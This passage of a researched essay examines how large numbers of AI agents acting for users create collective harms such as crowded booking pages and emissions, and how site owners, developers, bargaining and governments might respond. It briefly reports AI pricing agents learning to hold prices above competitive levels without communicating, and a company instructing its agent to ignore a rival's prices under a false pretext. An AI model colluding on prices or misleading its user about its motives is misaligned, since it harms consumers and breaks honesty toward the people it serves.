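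Both methods fail if one user can send many agents. With 1,000 people and one agent each, each person has a 4% chance of getting a table. A user who sends 50 agents has an 86% chance of getting at least one. If everyone then does the same, everyone's chance is about 4% again, and the restaurant must process 50,000 entries instead of 1,000.

The owner therefore has to count people rather than agents. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) propose credentials that would link each agent to a person or company who can be held responsible for its actions, probably without revealing a name to the site. This would shut out people who can't prove who they are, and a reseller could still borrow friends' identities.

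Tomašev and colleagues suggest an auction in which every user's agent gets the same amount of a virtual currency to bid with, an idea adapted from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. This lets people express how much they want something without favouring the rich. A user could spend most of the currency on the one table they care about and forgo other things. Ideally the result passes Dworkin's "envy test", meaning that no user would prefer anyone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need some other protection.

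Owners also have their own interests. A restaurant has good reason to keep its page working but no reason to worry about emissions from its customers' flights, and the atmosphere has no owner to limit them. A large shop might use crowding as an excuse to block agents that compare its prices with a rival's. Kapoor and colleagues want competition regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents, but such a rule would have to allow genuine limits on load.

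### What developers can change

A site owner can protect one site, but a developer can change how its agents behave on every site. The developer's simplest tool is a limit on retries. Network engineers have long used a rule under which a program waits one second after its first failure and doubles the wait after each further failure. Over ten minutes, an agent that follows this rule sends 10 requests, while one that retries every second sends 600. The waits also need a random element, because otherwise 100,000 copies that fail in the same second will all retry in the same second.

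Randomizing agents' choices helps wherever copies crowd together. If each agent had tossed a coin to choose between the two identical roads, they would have avoided nearly all of the delay. The odds have to suit the resource's capacity, so a developer needs some idea of what that capacity is. Running agents on several models is less reliable. Mixing models made no clear difference in the freight simulation, and in Kohli's simulated market, varying the selling rules reduced forced selling but adding providers did not.

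Staggering agents' actions does not reduce a proportional harm such as carbon dioxide emissions, because it narrows the spread around the average without lowering the average. To lower the average, a developer would have to change what agents choose, for example by ranking lower-emission flights higher, or persuade users to travel less.

The main objection to relying on developers is competition. An agent that waits will lose the table to one that doesn't, and its user may switch. How much this matters depends partly on the developer's size. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why in a model of a different problem. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings, but the workers then spend less and every firm in the market loses sales. With 100 equal firms, each bears only 1% of the loss it causes, while a monopolist bears all of it and so replaces fewer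 workers.

By the same logic, when a developer's agents send 1% of the requests to a crowded page, the delays they cause fall almost entirely on people who aren't its users. A developer that sends 59%, Muse's share of all agent requests in October, would often slow down its own users. Monoculture therefore makes crowding more likely but also gives the largest developer a motive to prevent it, although only to protect its own users and not diners who book by hand.

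### Bargaining between agents

Agents might also settle matters among themselves. In experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, naming a lead agent to rank the jobs helped teams share a budget. But strangers who want the same table would have to trust the lead agent with their plans and trust its owner not to favour some users over others. Bargaining requires less trust, because each agent can refuse a bad deal.

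The economist Ronald Coase set out the argument for bargaining in 1960. For example, a delivery firm might save £3 by sending a truck down a street where its fumes bother 50 residents, each of whom would pay 10p to avoid them, or £5 in all. If the residents have a right to clean air, the firm would have to pay them £5 to use the street, so it sends the truck another way. If the firm has a right to use the street, the residents can pay it £4 to send the truck another way, and both sides gain. The truck takes the detour in either case, and the right determines only who pays. If the short cut saved £8 instead, the truck would use the street whoever held the right.

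In practice nobody arranges 50 payments of 8p, because the transaction costs of finding the residents and agreeing a price would far exceed the cost of the fumes. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, predicts that agents will reduce transaction costs dramatically. In a research plan for ARIA, a British public funding agency, Obadia (2026) describes them as already collapsing.

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay by Krier, takes the idea furthest. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines a parent whose child has asthma. The parent's agent broadcasts a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street, and each truck's agent instantly decides whether to pay or take another route. The price drops to zero for a neighbour in labour who needs to reach the hospital. If a factory wants to emit more, the agents of 10,000 residents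 can immediately form a coalition and name a single price. Krier thinks this would use local knowledge that no planner has and replace blanket bans with payments that reflect how much each person minds.

One difficulty is that a resident may demand far more than their actual loss. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which homeowners privately enter the least they would accept and software combines the entries into one offer at a common price. Overstating your minimum should then only risk losing the deal. But if everyone must consent and receive the same price, the most reluctant owner sets it. If 99 owners would accept £1,000 each and one would accept no less than £5,000, the developer has to pay £500,000 to cover losses of £104,000, so a building worth £300,000 to the developer doesn't get built. Krier also suggests taxing people on the prices they claim, which would discourage bluffing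 but would also tax people whose high prices are honest.

### Where bargaining breaks down

Two agents with an enforceable contract should be the easiest case. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a board game in which each player owns chips of one colour and must spend a chip of the right colour to enter a square. The players can promise to spend chips on each other's moves, but they can also break those promises. Across six models, each playing against a copy of itself, pairs earned 77% of the best possible joint score without a contract, and 89% when they could first agree on one that software enforced.

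The wording of a contract mattered too. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with an enforced contract, and 46% when the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it. Agents with the ordinary-language contract proposed and accepted only about half as many further trades as those with the enforced one, apparently because they relied too heavily on what they had already agreed. On boards where one player could manage alone, contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's, so the stronger player had little reason to sign. Most of the models were small or at least a year old, and newer ones may bargain better.

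Larger groups face a problem that cheap negotiation can't solve. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that if 60 out of 100 firms agreed to limit layoffs, the coalition would take account of only 60% of the harm its members cause. Each member would also earn more by breaking the agreement, whatever the others did. Giving every worker an AI agent to negotiate for free would reduce the excess layoffs but not eliminate them, because much of the harm falls on rival firms, which have no part in a deal between a firm and its own workers.

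Part of their argument is weaker for a booking page, because firms can't observe one another's plans to automate, while a website can count requests and punish an agent that breaks an agreement to limit them. But an agent can still refuse to join the agreement and reload freely while the others hold back. If the website forces that agent to comply, the limit becomes a quota instead of a voluntary agreement.

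Coase's argument also needs clear rights. Nobody has settled whether an agent is entitled to reload a page 600 times or other diners are entitled to a page that loads quickly. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) reviews research finding that programs that learn by trial and error may never reach the best joint outcome without property rights. Krier accepts that people have to choose the starting rights collectively, and that the choice affects more than who pays. A poor farmer may sell a right to clean water cheaply because the farmer needs cash, not because the pollution does little harm.

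People who are not yet born can't bargain. Those alive in 2080 might gladly pay today's travellers to take flights with lower emissions, but they have no way to send the money back. A government could come close to such a deal by borrowing to pay for emissions cuts and leaving later taxpayers with the debt, but people alive now would set the terms for both sides.

Unequal agents cause problems even among people alive today. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a marketplace that Anthropic ran for a week in December 2025, in which agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $38 when a weaker model represented the seller and $65 when a stronger one did. People with the weaker model gave their deals almost the same fairness ratings as people with the stronger one, since they couldn't see what price a stronger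 model would have got them. If better agents win better deals, users also have a reason to buy more computing for every negotiation, and the energy this uses is another externality.

Finally, sellers can use the same channel that lets residents form a coalition to form a cartel. They may not even need the channel to keep prices high. Baronchelli cites experiments in which simple pricing programs, and later agents built on language models, learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions altered how far prices rose.

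### What governments can do

A cap suits harms that build up in proportion to use, because it limits the total without anyone having to work out which emissions came from agents. The European carbon market shows that a cap can work, but that much depends on coverage and political will. A tax makes the price predictable but doesn't fix the total. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on each automated task fully corrects the problem in their model. They note that a tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that rival firms would never show one another. The tax needn't be exact, because the loss grows with the square of the excess, so a tax that removes half of the excess removes three-quarters of the loss.

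In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) are less confident about taxes when people disagree about how much harm an activity does. They propose that each user pay or receive money according to how far their use is above or below the average, at a rate that depends on a public measure of the result. On a booking page where the average agent sends 10 requests, an agent that sent 600 would pay for 590, with a higher rate the slower the page became. Their case is theoretical, and the scheme would fail if a user could split the 600 requests among 60 agents.

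Liability works well when one agent does one person an obvious wrong, like the agent that took another user's place in a gym class. It works badly when many agents each do a little harm. If 100,000 agents cost a booking company £100,000, each user's share is £1, and no company will sue over that. Suing developers is more practical. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let people harmed by a drug recover damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because nobody could tell which company had made the pills. A court could divide the cost of an overloaded booking page among developers in the same way. But it would first have to decide what anyone did wrong, because each agent did something acceptable, whereas every maker of that drug had sold a harmful product.

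Requiring developers to report aggregate effects would make charges, quotas and caps easier to set, though it would not limit anything directly. A developer could report how many requests its agents sent to each large service each hour, and the average emissions of the flights they booked, without revealing anything about individual users. Companies would object that such figures help their competitors.

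The United States has so far chosen a much weaker approach. In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties.

### Should an agent consider anyone but its user?

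Agents can sometimes show restraint without making their users worse off. An agent that chooses between two identical roads by tossing a coin serves its user as well as any other driver would. But on Pigou's roads, an agent that takes the wide road to benefit everyone else delays its own user, and people disagree about whether an agent should do that.

Kapoor and colleagues want "agent advocates" that act only in their users' interests. They worry less about crowding than about the companies behind the agents. An agent that knows its user intimately and answers to a platform could steer purchases, harvest data and enforce the company's rules, even if no one had good reason to accept those rules. Kapoor and colleagues concede that loyal agents do not solve collective action problems. They would leave those to outside institutions, including independent clearinghouses. Agents' transactions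 would pass through these clearinghouses, which would watch for fraud, collusion and harm to third parties.

Gabriel and colleagues hold that an assistant should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, under principles that emerge from fair public deliberation. In Krier's view, which lies between the two, the law sets the outer limit, the provider's terms come next, and the agent advocates tirelessly for the user within those limits. All of them accept that an agent should obey the law, so they disagree about harm that the law allows.

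Agents could reduce the total substantially by giving even a little weight to other people's time. If every agent on Pigou's roads treated an hour of other people's time as worth a tenth of an hour of its user's, it would count the narrow road as taking *x* + 0.1*x* hours. That equals the hour on the wide road when *x* is about 0.91. The average trip would fall from 60 minutes to 55, a third of the improvement that the toll achieves. Users on the wide road would arrive about five minutes after the others, but no later than if every agent had been purely loyal. Any of them could save those five minutes by switching to a purely loyal agent, so the arrangement is stable only if users accept it or have no such agent to switch to.

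The strongest reason to prefer loyalty is that users can't easily check an agent's motives. A company could tell its agent not to look at a rival's prices and say this reduces the load on the rival's server. Pure loyalty removes that excuse, but it relies on clearinghouses, tolls and caps that mostly don't exist yet. A published rule would partly address both concerns. If a developer states that its agents reload a page at most ten times, users and outsiders can check whether they do, and the agent doesn't have to guess how much harm an eleventh reload would cause.

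### Who may decide for millions?

Somebody still has to choose the published rule. Baronchelli draws on Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* called a representative an "actor" and the person represented the "author". The author is bound by any agreement the actor makes with the author's permission. An AI agent fits this description well, since a user authorises it to book a table and must honour the booking. But none of the 100,000 users who each authorised a booking authorised a crash, and nobody authorised the going prices and standard terms that thousands of agents settle on when they deal with one another.

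A user can tell one agent to hold back, but no user has given a developer permission to hold back on behalf of millions. A developer with more than half of the agent traffic that sets a retry limit is in effect making a rule for most of that traffic. That seems tolerable for retries, since the limit affects each user little and a website could impose it itself. It is harder to defend a developer making everyone's agent pay $20 more for a flight with lower emissions, because that is close to a tax and no legislature has voted for it.

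Hobbes would have given all the governing powers to a single sovereign. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to act as separate sovereigns, each governing its own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli would prefer to divide the powers among different institutions, as financial markets do. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues add in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that people should have a say in the values built into such institutions, even if AI systems eventually design and run them, because people will live with the results.

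Baronchelli's proposed test is whether a person harmed by the combined effect of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right. A diner who loses out under a restaurant's quota can complain to the restaurant, and a driver who resents a city's toll can vote against the mayor. But a traveller whose agent ranks flights by a rule the developer has never published may not know there is anything to complain about.
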